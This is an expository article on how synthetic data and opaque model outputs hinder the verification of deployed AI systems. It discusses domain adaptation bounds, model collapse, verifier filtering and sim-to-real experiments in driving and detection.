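# Synthetic Data and Unexplained Model Outputs as Obstacles to Verifying Deployed AI Systems

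## Synthetic data, opaque outputs and what it means to verify a deployed system

Synthetic data is data that a program produces rather than data recorded from the world. The program, called the generator, may be a simulator, a generative model or a statistical procedure. Developers train AI systems on synthetic data, and some test them on it too. Many AI systems also give opaque outputs, meaning outputs for which nobody can give a reason that others could check against what the model computed. Synthetic data and opaque outputs each make it harder to show that a system will work where people use it, and a system can have both problems.

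The difficulty is easiest to see in driverless cars, where a mistake can kill, but it also arises in automated ad placement. One model handles ad delivery, in which the platform chooses who sees an ad within the audience the advertiser set. Another, a brand-safety classifier, rates pages or videos to keep ads away from harmful content.

### Training, testing and deployment

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. In the most common kind of training, developers give it examples, compare its outputs with the right answers (the labels), and adjust the numbers to reduce the error, repeating this until the error stops falling. A low error on these examples is weak evidence that the model works, because it may have memorised them. So developers set some examples aside before training and score the finished model on those. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate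 the True Error* (2025) describes testing on this held-out data as the prevailing way to evaluate a model. If the score is good enough, developers deploy the model, which means using it on inputs that nobody has labelled.

The score is an estimate from a sample, and it holds for the population that the sample came from. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians in ten thousand daytime test images. In use, a fifth of the pedestrians appear at night, and it misses 30% of those. Its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%, nearly seven times the reported figure. Testing it on another million daytime images would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not measure the miss rate at night.

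A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It can arise without any change to the model. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* gives the example of a driverless fleet that moves to a city with a different type of bus. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore recommends in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) that accuracy figures come with test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. For a driving system, those conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, make up its operational design domain.

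### Kinds of synthetic data

The terminology for synthetic data is not yet settled, and the term itself covers several quite different things. *Overview of synthetic data in the context of AI systems*, a technical report from the international standards body ISO, was a draft awaiting approval in June 2026.

To make a rendered scene, someone builds a place, such as a town, out of 3D models, and software draws what a camera would see there. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on a game engine, works this way. The program can label the images automatically because it already has the position of each object it places, such as a fire hydrant. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, describe a project that used CARLA to make labelled images of street objects that are too rare in ordinary footage.

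A generative model can also produce the scene, without anyone building a virtual town by hand. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, announced a "World Model" that generates both camera images and lidar data (distance readings from laser pulses). It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large collection of videos. Waymo's engineers can request a tornado or an elephant in plain language. They can also send the simulated car down a route that the original car never took, where the images break down if the method only reconstructs a recorded drive. The announcement doesn't include a measurement of fidelity, meaning how closely the synthetic data match real data in the respects that affect the system under test. A simulated elephant could look realistic in the camera images while its lidar data are wrong.

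Language models write training text for other models, and models also supply labels or descriptions that people would otherwise write. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, had one model caption 10,400 photographs of bears and big cats. They then passed the captions to four image generators to recreate the pictures, and the generators had to invent whatever the captions left out.

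Another kind of synthetic data is a statistical copy of real records. A hospital, for example, might fit a generator to its patient table, sample artificial patients from it and share those. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that in general neither the hospital nor the recipient knows which properties of the original the copy preserves. The US Census Bureau addresses this for its 2020 census by guaranteeing accuracy for a chosen set of statistics, but analysts have no such guarantee for anything outside that set.

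Finally, software can simulate customers or viewers, whose choices are then used in place of real people's. Liu and David report a pricing system whose developers used simulated customers both to train and to evaluate it. An ad system built the same way would learn from simulated people who respond as its programmers assumed real people would.

### Why developers use it anyway

Some events are so rare that sensors seldom record them. Waymo reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions in simulation, and argues that the rarest events are almost impossible to record at scale. *AI Insights Synthetic Data*, a UK government guide, makes the same argument about extreme weather. Collecting real data can also be expensive or, as with collisions, dangerous. Odunlami and colleagues note that labelling images by hand is slow, tedious and prone to error.

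Of the reasons for using synthetic data, privacy comes with the most caveats. Kulynych and colleagues describe a mathematical limit: anyone who obtains accurate enough answers to roughly *n* simple questions about a dataset of *n* people can reconstruct private details of most of them. A synthetic copy that guaranteed accurate answers to every question would therefore expose the people it came from. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, warns in *Synthetic data* that attackers can infer identities from the output of some generators. It suggests suppressing outliers or adding differential privacy (calibrated noise that masks any one person's presence), but concedes that this may make the data less useful. Suppressing outliers is awkward for safety testing because they are often the cases a tester most needs.

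### Training on synthetic data and testing on it

Synthetic data carries different risks in training and in testing. If developers train on synthetic data and test on real data, the test can expose the generator's mistakes, but if they test on synthetic data, those mistakes become part of the test.

*SecretFan* (2026), a study of a privacy-preserving data generator, shows how much a model's score can depend on whether the training and test data are original or generated. It tested the combinations of the two and scored each by R², which measures how well predictions fit the actual values. Across all datasets, the score was highest when the training and test data were both generated, and it dropped when one was generated and the other original. The study presents the high score as a sign that the generator copied the relationships in the data well. That may be right, but generated data that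 are more regular than the original would also raise the score, and only the mixed comparisons test the generated data against the original. Momha (2025), in *The Synthetic Mirror*, calls this hazard "artificial confidence", meaning high scores on generated data that do not carry over to the real world.

Synthetic tests can still be useful when real test sets are too small to give a stable estimate of a model's error. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* analyzes theoretically how generated examples can help. The result depends heavily on the generator's quality where real examples are scarce, which is also where that quality is hardest to check.

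### Opaque outputs

"Phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard on an apparently empty road, is an output that urgently needs an explanation. IEEE Spectrum, writing about events up to 2023, described its cause as still a mystery.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two causes of opacity. The computation may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, as in most deep neural networks, or the owner may keep it secret. Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. She reports that a published model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives another example of secrecy, in which Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's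 proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. Disclosure would end the secrecy, but it would do little to explain a neural network whose parameters are already public and still impossible to summarise. An ad platform's delivery model may well be both secret and too complicated to comprehend.

NIST distinguishes transparency, which concerns what happened in a system, from explainability, which concerns how it reached a decision, and interpretability, which concerns why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. Accuracy is separate from all three, so publishing every detail of a model doesn't make it accurate, and an opaque model can be right nearly always. According to NIST, however, outsiders have trouble telling whether an opaque system is accurate, and more trouble as the system changes.

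Organisations may face a trade-off between a model's accuracy and its explainability, according to NIST. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, and her evidence is good for tables of meaningful features such as age or income. For computer vision, she grants that deep learning brought major gains and argues only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. The question is therefore less settled for driverless cars, which rely heavily on cameras.

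When developers can't read a model directly, they often turn to a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output supplied afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually determined the output. Rudin shows that a second model can closely reproduce the original's predictions without providing a faithful explanation of them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model could closely imitate its predictions by using race, and an explanation based on that second model would cite a factor the original never used.

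### Verification, validation and assurance

Automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the system detects an imminent collision, is a good example because its requirements are concrete. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, adopted a standard in May 2024 that gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to fit such systems, with pedestrian detection, to new cars and light trucks, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The standard describes the pedestrian dummy in some detail, including its posture, visual properties and radar reflection. It also covers lighting and has a procedure for false activation, where the car brakes with nothing to hit.

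Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. For example, engineers put the specified dummy on a test track, drive the car toward it at the specified speed and see whether the car stops.

Validation means showing that those requirements, and the system, are right for the conditions of actual use. NIST uses the ISO definition, which is based on evidence that requirements "for a specific intended use or application" have been met. On real roads, those conditions include pedestrians in many kinds of clothing. Spivey (2024) reported tests of three 2023 cars that approached a crossing mannequin at 40 km/h under three levels of street lighting. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to show the movement of the limbs. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 hit it in 84% and 88% of runs, while the Subaru Forester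 hit it only once, as Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reported. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the reflective strips.

Those strips exist to make road workers visible to drivers. A car could therefore pass every test with a plainly dressed dummy and still fail to protect the people who most often stand in the road. Even so, *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from IIHS, the insurers' institute behind the tests, reports that pedestrian braking systems in general cut pedestrian crashes by 27%. The tests measured what the cars did, not how the makers trained them, so the results give no reason to blame synthetic data.

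Assurance is justified confidence in a system, together with the evidence and argument that support it. For the braking system, this would include track results, crash statistics, and a reason to think that the tested outfits represent the untested ones. A safety case is such an argument written out in structured form for a stated use. Opacity is most harmful here, because engineers who don't know why a car ignored the strips can't predict what else it would ignore, and have to test one outfit after another.

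### The argument in steps

The concern about synthetic data and opaque outputs together comes down to a short chain of reasoning:

1. A generator leaves things out, and a model that learns from its data gets no examples of what is missing.
2. If the test data come from the same generator, they lack the same cases, so the test cannot reveal the omission.
3. If the model's outputs are opaque, engineers cannot find the omission by inspecting its reasons either.
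4. The omission therefore surfaces in use.

Few dispute that generators leave things out. *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* (2025) attributes the difference between synthetic and real data mainly to the generator's unavoidable error. Simulators also idealise, and Liu and David list friction, changes of light and sensor delays among the details simulators ignore. They describe how the resulting reality gap, the difference between behaviour in simulation and in the world, carries over into the trained model. The gap need not carry over in full, because a model can give correct outputs for things absent from its training data, and developers can encourage this by randomly varying the simulated lighting and textures. Liu and David cite an object detector that did better after such training than after training on real data alone.

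Odunlami and colleagues prove that no measure computed from synthetic data can distinguish a model that handles the cases missing from that data correctly from one that gets them all wrong. To show that such bad models exist, they trained image classifiers on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. The error was at most 0.5% on synthetic images and reached 99.25% on real ones. Nobody trains a product this way, and they say that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a model. When they trained 90 ordinary networks on synthetic images alone, synthetic and real errors rose and fell together, quite closely for some generators. A synthetic test therefore usually gives a hint about real performance, but it can't give the upper limit on real error that a safety argument needs.

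Inspection is less decisive than it appears in this chain of steps. Readable reasons would help only if the reader thought to ask about the missing case. The conclusion also depends on nothing else catching the omission first. Most developers who use synthetic data mix it with real data, which may include the missing case, and a single well-chosen test on a real road can expose the omission.

Each step in the argument needs its own kind of evidence. Mathematical analysis can establish what a test on generated data can reveal in principle. Laboratory experiments that train models on synthetic data and test them on real data measure how much a generator's omissions reduce performance in practice, and paired trials in simulation and on the road show whether the simulated test misses problems that the real one catches. To evaluate inspection, researchers can check explanations against models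 whose workings they already know. Recalls, crash investigations and outside audits of ad platforms document problems found in use, but public records rarely identify the training data, so investigators can seldom trace a failure back to a generator. The inference in the last step depends on whether proofs, statistical guarantees, monitoring during operation or safety cases can help developers catch an omission before it does harm, without relying on a synthetic test score or a readable reason.

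## Mathematical results on learning from generated data

Well before generative models became common, learning theorists were studying models trained on one kind of data and used on another. A typical example was a spam filter trained on one group's email and used by someone else. The same mathematics applies when a model is trained on data from a simulator and has to work on a real road.

### An upper limit on real-world error

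Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a model's error in the place where people use it. The limit covers models that answer yes or no, such as a detector that decides whether an image contains a pedestrian. For synthetic training data it takes this form:

real error ≤ synthetic error + ½ × divergence + joint error

Synthetic error is the share of synthetic examples that the model gets wrong. Developers can measure it as precisely as they like, because they can generate as many labelled examples as they need.

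Divergence compares the synthetic and real images without using labels. Any two models of the type the developer is considering will disagree with each other on some fraction of the synthetic images and some fraction of the real ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs of models, so it ranges from 0 to 2. A developer can approximate it by training a classifier to tell synthetic images from real ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the divergence is near zero. If it separates them perfectly, half the divergence is 1, and the limit is useless because no error rate exceeds 100%.

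The joint error is the smallest sum of synthetic error and real error that any single model under consideration achieves. If it is large, none of these models does well on both synthetic and real data, so training on synthetic data cannot produce one that does.

A model's real error is at most the best joint model's real error plus the rate at which the two models disagree on real images. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on synthetic images by at most half the divergence. Two models can disagree on a synthetic image only if at least one of them is wrong about it, so their synthetic disagreement is at most the sum of their synthetic errors. Adding these inequalities gives the limit.

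If a detector has a synthetic error of 2%, a divergence of 0.06 and a joint error of 1%, its real error is at most 2% + 3% + 1% = 6%. The developer can measure the synthetic error and estimate the divergence, but the joint error includes a model's error on real images, which the developer can't measure without labels for those images. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating the joint error usually requires at least some labelled data from the place of use. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) states that researchers without such labels assume the joint error is low.

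That assumption can fail even when every measurable quantity looks good. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) give an example in which each input is a single number and each model is a cut-off that answers yes below some value and no above it. The training examples sit at evenly spaced points, and the real examples sit midway between them. The right answer is no for every training example and yes for every real one. If the points are close together, the divergence is almost zero. Each set is easy to classify on its own, and no input has two conflicting labels, yet the best model on the training examples gets nearly every real example wrong. They prove that, for any learning method without labelled real data, a small divergence doesn't guarantee success unless the joint error is small too.

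The example is contrived, but milder versions are easy to imagine. Suppose a language model writes training pages for a brand-safety classifier and uses a certain slang word only in the abusive ones, while on real pages friends use the word with each other. The generated pages could read just like real ones, even though the correct rating for a page containing that word differs between the two.

A more basic problem is that the limit is too high to be informative for large neural networks. The divergence is estimated from finite samples, so the full theorem adds a term for that uncertainty, and the term grows with the flexibility of the model type (its VC dimension). With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled images of each kind, this term alone is more than 20, or 2,000%. The formula is useful for identifying what real error depends on, but an engineer couldn't put its value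 into a safety case.

Even small amounts of labelled real data help. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a weighted mix, in which mistakes on real examples get weight α and mistakes on synthetic ones get 1 − α. The weighted error differs from the real error by at most (1 − α) × (½ × divergence + joint error). A higher α reduces the effect of the unmeasured joint error but makes the model depend more on a small sample.

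### Model collapse in the simplest case

The limit above concerns one generator and one model. Generated data can also end up in the training set of the next generator, whose output can then help train the one after that. The degradation that can follow is called model collapse, and a bell curve is enough to show it.

Suppose we draw n numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance σ² and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. These are the sample's average and its mean squared distance from that average. We then draw n new numbers from the fitted distribution, discard the old ones and repeat.

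The fitted variance comes out slightly too small on average. Measured from the true mean, the sample's mean squared distance has expected value σ². Measured from the sample's own average, it is smaller by the squared gap between that average and the true mean, and the expected value of this squared gap is σ²/n. So:

expected fitted variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (1 − 1/n)

Each round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor. With n = 100, that factor is 0.99, so the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. Most runs keep less than that, because a few runs with high variance raise the average. The median run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate and holds the expected variance constant, but the median run still falls to about 36% of the original variance.

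Rare cases disappear first. At the start, about one number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the mean hasn't moved by the time the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, only about one in 1.4 million lies that far out, and the share within one original standard deviation of the mean has risen from 68% to 90%. Typical samples therefore still look plausible.

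Categorical data can lose rare categories permanently. If one street scene in 1,000 contains a wheelchair user, a sample of 1,000 scenes has a 37% chance of containing none. A generator that copies the sample's frequencies would then never produce a wheelchair user, and no later round could bring them back. A category that appears in a tenth of the scenes has practically no chance of disappearing in one round.

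### The original experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the best-known statement of the claim for modern generative models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, when a model loses the rare cases, from late collapse, when its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less. They attribute collapse mainly to finite sampling, but also to models that can't represent the true distribution, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, and to imperfect training procedures.

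*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that finite sampling alone is enough to cause collapse. When the data are categories, the process ends once every sample falls in the same category, and a category that starts with share q has probability q of being the one left. For normal distributions, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, even with the unbiased variance estimate. The expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the mean drifts randomly. The proofs assume that each generation learns only from the latest model's output. The article originally misprinted this condition, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) fixed it in *Author Correction*.

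Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. The researchers then had the model continue each passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) with another 64, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on this dataset, and so on, in five runs with different random seeds.

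When no original text was kept, the models still learned part of the task but lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean either a range of losses or a starting and ending score. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original text, the degradation was minor. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits in different colours. The output was very repetitive, but penalising repetition doubled the perplexity.

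The experiment is decent evidence of degradation, but it involved one small model, and the decoding method may have contributed. The models generated text by beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and so leaves out unusual ones even without sampling error. The result with 10% real text also weakens the practical warning, since few developers would discard all their real data.

### Keeping the real data

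Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when each round's generated data are added to the earlier data instead of replacing them. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Replacing the data raised the test error round after round at every model size, while accumulating them kept it level or lowered it. Because accumulating data also enlarges the dataset, they ran a control that replaced the data each round with a larger set of purely generated stories. Performance still got worse, though more slowly.

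A linear model shows why. If new data replace old, each round adds a similar amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the newest batch in round i makes up only 1/i of the dataset, and its contribution to the squared error is proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded however many rounds follow. In the control condition, each round adds error in proportion to 1/i, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit.

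An experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues with images of faces shows that the ceiling on average error doesn't protect rare features. The error still rose slowly when the data accumulated. The generated faces kept the main differences, such as gender, but the models seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also acknowledge that in an earlier experiment by other researchers, on a much smaller dataset, image quality deteriorated fast even with accumulation.

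Decay may not always occur, even without fresh real data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a mathematical model in which successive learners settle on a stable, structured dataset. The model leaves out the nonlinearity of practical networks.

### Why a small synthetic share can still matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic about mixing in *Strong Model Collapse*. They report that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that ever larger training sets stop improving performance.

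Suppose a linear model is trained on data in which a share p is synthetic and follows a slightly wrong rule, while the rest follows the right one. With unlimited data, the model converges to a weighted average of the two rules, with weight p on the wrong one. The remaining squared error is p² times the squared mismatch between the rules. Adding more data in the same proportions doesn't remove this error, and neither does reweighting the examples unless the weight on synthetic data goes to zero.

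At p = 1% this remainder is one ten-thousandth of the mismatch, and at 10% it is one hundredth. The 1% claim is therefore correct but easy to misread. Progress eventually stops, but in many applications the remainder would be too small to matter. The paper's definition of synthetic data is also unusually broad. It includes any training data whose distribution differs from the test distribution, so badly labelled photographs count.

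When the mismatch is large, bigger models generally degrade more. The theory predicts that this trend can reverse, though without eliminating the degradation, once models are big enough to fit every training example exactly. Dohmatob and colleagues found support for the theory in experiments with GPT-2 language models and small image networks.

This result is compatible with the one about accumulation, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied whether error keeps growing from round to round, while Dohmatob and colleagues studied whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. A developer who keeps the real data and mixes in generated data can avoid runaway degradation and still have an error, caused by a flaw in the generator, that a larger dataset does not remove.

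### Filtering generated data

Developers often filter generated data before training on it. Researchers call the filter a verifier, and it may be a compiler, a person or another model. It accepts or rejects individual examples, which is a much narrower task than verifying a deployed system.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, explain why a filter can make such a difference. By the data processing inequality, no computation on a dataset can increase the information it contains about its source. A model that trains on its own output without outside information can at best preserve what it already had. A compiler that rejects broken programs adds outside information, and Li and colleagues attribute large gains in mathematics and programming to such checks.

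The outside signal must stay fixed. Researchers describe a judge model that they retrained repeatedly on its own verdicts. Its acceptance rate fell in every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the texts under review never changed. Each critique looked reasonable on its own, so the drift could not be detected from inside the loop.

A stable verifier can still be wrong. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear model in which the verifier has its own estimate of the right answer and accepts examples close enough to it. Filtering removes some of the random error in the trained model but adds the verifier's bias. One round helps if it removes more error than it adds, which requires an accurate verifier and plenty of accepted examples.

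Over many rounds, with a growing number of accepted examples, the trained model converges to the verifier's estimate. A stricter filter makes it converge faster, but to the same estimate. Suppose the true value of a parameter is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 10.5. A model that starts at 12 ends up closer to the truth, and one that starts at 10.2 ends up further away. In the long run, filtering therefore helps only if the verifier's error is smaller than that of the model the developer could fit to the real data alone.

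Yi and colleagues tested this on a generator of handwritten digits that started with just 500 real images. In each round they kept the 10% of generated digits that the verifier rated most realistic. After 40 rounds the best generator scored 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without a filter, quality fell sharply. But the strongest verifier had been trained on all 60,000 images, so much of the generator's improvement came indirectly from real data. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains, and with the weakest ones quality stalled early or got worse.

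Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can be too strict. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) assume a verifier that measures the error of each answer the old model generates and accepts only answers with errors below a threshold. Lowering the threshold leaves fewer examples. When the old model's errors are larger than the random variation in its answers, the accepted examples also tend to be those it already answered accurately. If training then updates only some of the model's parameters, the final error can fall and then rise as the threshold is lowered.

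They also find that adding some randomness to the generated answers can reduce the error. With no randomness, every generated answer lies exactly on the old linear model's line, so fitting a new line to the points the verifier keeps gives the same line again. Random variation produces some answers that are better than the old model's, which the verifier can then select.

### When anyone can check that synthetic data helped

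Kulynych and colleagues analyse augmentation, in which a developer adds synthetic examples to a real training set. They argue that augmentation can lower the model's error on the population where it will be used only if the generator draws on relevant information that the original training set lacks. A generator fitted only to the developer's dataset can smooth out some noise, but it can't supply a group of patients who were never in the records. In studies they cite, this kind of augmentation did at most modestly better than simple methods such as duplicating under-represented records.

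An outside source can supply the missing information, but to check whether it did, the developer needs a labelled test set that represents the intended population. Developers often turn to augmentation because they are short of such data. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that improves in internal tests after augmentation and is then deployed at a hospital with different patients. The internal tests can't show whether the improvement will hold at the second hospital, or even whether augmentation will make the model perform worse there.

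A developer with too few suitable examples to train a model may still have enough to test it, because testing can take hundreds of examples where training would take thousands. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 representative labelled images, for instance, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, whatever data it trained on. But a test of that size would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million images.

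Two of their cases show the difference. Developers of image generators replaced poor captions in their training data with detailed, model-written ones, and could confirm on established benchmarks that the generators followed instructions better. Researchers in medical imaging used generated images to make diagnostic models more consistent across patient groups and hospitals. They had labelled data to test this, but a developer preparing a model for another hospital might not. When researchers use synthetic data to estimate an unknown quantity, such as a treatment's average effect, they have no right answer to test the estimate against.

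### Assumptions that deployed systems break

These theorems generally assume one fixed real population, but driverless fleets move to new cities and advertisers change their campaigns. A bound for the old population gives no guarantee for the new one unless someone can establish how the two are related. The domain adaptation bound also weights all mistakes equally. A detector with an error rate below 1% could miss all wheelchair users if they appear in fewer than 1% of images.

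Most of the exact formulas are for linear models with normally distributed inputs. Yi and colleagues concede that for natural language there may be no single true model for training to approach, in which case nobody could measure a verifier's bias as a distance from it. Experiments on neural networks mostly agree with the theory about the direction of an effect, but a numerical guarantee would need stronger support.

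The loop behind model collapse, in which models are repeatedly trained on generated data, fits some systems much better than others. A hand-built simulator such as CARLA doesn't retrain on its own images, so its flaws don't compound. The analysis by Dohmatob and colleagues fits such simulators more closely, although its main case assumes that real and synthetic inputs look alike and differ only in their labels, which isn't true of many rendered images. A generator that learns from large video collections would be closer to the loop if those collections began to fill with generated clips.

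Ad delivery has a different kind of loop, in which the platform's model learns from the responses of people it selected to see ads. Those responses are real, so the collapse theorems don't apply, but the model gets no responses from people it never selects. If the platform filled that gap with simulated viewers, it could check them only by showing the ads to some of the people the model had left out.

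## Experiments with models trained on synthetic data

Mathematical limits on a model's error on real data are rarely usable for neural networks, so researchers measure that error directly by training a model on synthetic data and testing it on real data. The most informative experiments also train the same model on real data alone, because a score of 70% is hard to interpret without that comparison.

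### Learning to drive from a video game

The usual experiment for driving uses labelled images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The task is semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to train on the game images, test on three collections of real street images (Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas) and score the 19 classes that all the collections share. The score for a class is the number of pixels that the model and the human labels both assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The average over classes is called mIoU.

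Scores have risen substantially. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, reports an average of 48.0% across the three real collections for the best method that uses ResNet-101, an older image network, pretrained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. CLOUDS, a method that starts from broader pretraining, reaches 54.7%. The best method built on a newer network, MiT-B5, averages 57.8%, and one built on a foundation model, a very large model with broad pretraining, averages 68.3%. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.3% on Cityscapes, 62.5% on BDD100K and 72.0% on Mapillary, an average of 68.6%.

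When Bai and colleagues trained their method on real street images from a different collection, it scored 67.6% on BDD100K and 78.5% on Mapillary. Training on game images instead lowered these scores by about 5 and 6.5 points, a small loss given that nobody had to label the game images by hand. But "synthetic only" describes just the last stage of training. The method relies on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, that were pretrained on enormous collections of mostly real pictures. Scores rose by 20 points while the game images stayed the same, so better pretraining probably accounts for much of the improvement. The choice of generator also matters. The survey notes that the foundation-model methods struggle when trained on Synthia, another synthetic street dataset.

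Domain randomisation, an older way to narrow the gap, randomly varies simulated lighting and textures so that the model doesn't rely on any one appearance. Researchers can also randomise the visual style of images after rendering them, as in the style-transfer paper. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025), a study of pallet detection, randomly generated scenes gave the best results of any purely synthetic training set on images unlike the training photographs. Detectors trained on real photographs still did better overall.

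### Adding synthetic images to real ones

Most developers have some real images and want to know whether to add synthetic ones. Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, tested this for village roads, where electric tricycles and roadside stalls are common but the main driving datasets rarely include them. They recorded footage from a car's dashboard in one county and built similar scenes in the game engine Unreal Engine. They then trained 13 object detectors on 4,200 real images alone, with 2,100 synthetic images added, and with 4,200 added.

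The test set was 517 real images. The score, mAP, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a detector for finding objects without raising false alarms, averaged over 14 object classes. These are the results for the larger detectors:

| Detector | Real only | 2,100 synthetic added | 4,200 synthetic added |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.733 | 0.758 | 0.707 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.714 | 0.736 | 0.699 |
| YOLO26m | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.710 |
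| YOLOv5mu | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.704 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.736 | 0.692 | 0.691 |

Zhu and colleagues tested 13 detectors with two amounts of added synthetic images. With 2,100 images, five detectors improved, seven got worse and one stayed the same, and the average score fell slightly. With 4,200, twelve got worse. They conclude that a moderate amount of synthetic data improves detection, and the best score, 0.758, came from the smaller addition, but the full results don't support this as a general rule.

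Some of these differences may be noise. The paper reports a single score for each detector and training set, and the real-only detectors were trained on a different computer with different batch sizes. The test images also came from the same 145 minutes of footage as the real training images, which gives real data an advantage it might not have on footage from another province.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether synthetic images help with rare objects, because the scores for each class cover only the smaller addition. The scores do show that stalls and railings stayed difficult, even though the virtual villages contained both stalls and guardrails. The larger detectors all scored at least 0.92 on cars, but none exceeded 0.59 on stalls, and scores on railings ranged from 0.024 to 0.470.

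Synthetic images help more reliably when real ones are scarce. The pallet study had only 160 real training images and used up to 500 synthetic ones. On test images similar to the real training set, a detector trained only on synthetic images outperformed, at best, one trained on a tenth of the real images. Training on both reduced the number of real images needed to reach a given score.

The order of training also matters. *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025) compares training on a mix of synthetic and real images with training on the synthetic images first and the real ones afterwards. With one image-generation method and 2.5% of the real training set, training in sequence scored 62.8 out of 100 and mixing scored 51.7. Training in sequence scored higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons across four generation methods and three amounts of real data. A plausible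 reason is that training on real images last can correct some of what the model learned from the synthetic ones.

*Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) has a stricter design. In the automated laboratories it covers, a camera checks pipettes for air bubbles. Bubbles are rare, and staff who tried to produce them on purpose succeeded only 46% of the time, so generated images were an attractive source of examples. The researchers fixed the training set at 2,240 images, so every synthetic image replaced a real one. Accuracy on real images barely changed with up to 25% synthetic images but was clearly worse with 100%.

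Training on fully synthetic data can match training on real data when the generator is good enough. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) tested models that trace microtubules, the thin protein filaments inside cells. Models trained on real images scored 0.66 for overlap with the correct tracing, and models trained on images from a diffusion model scored 0.67. Models trained on images from an older generator, which draws the filaments from a set of parameters, scored 0.43. Combining real and diffusion images raised the score to 0.69, but this gain is uncertain because the combination beat real images alone in only two of the four data splits.

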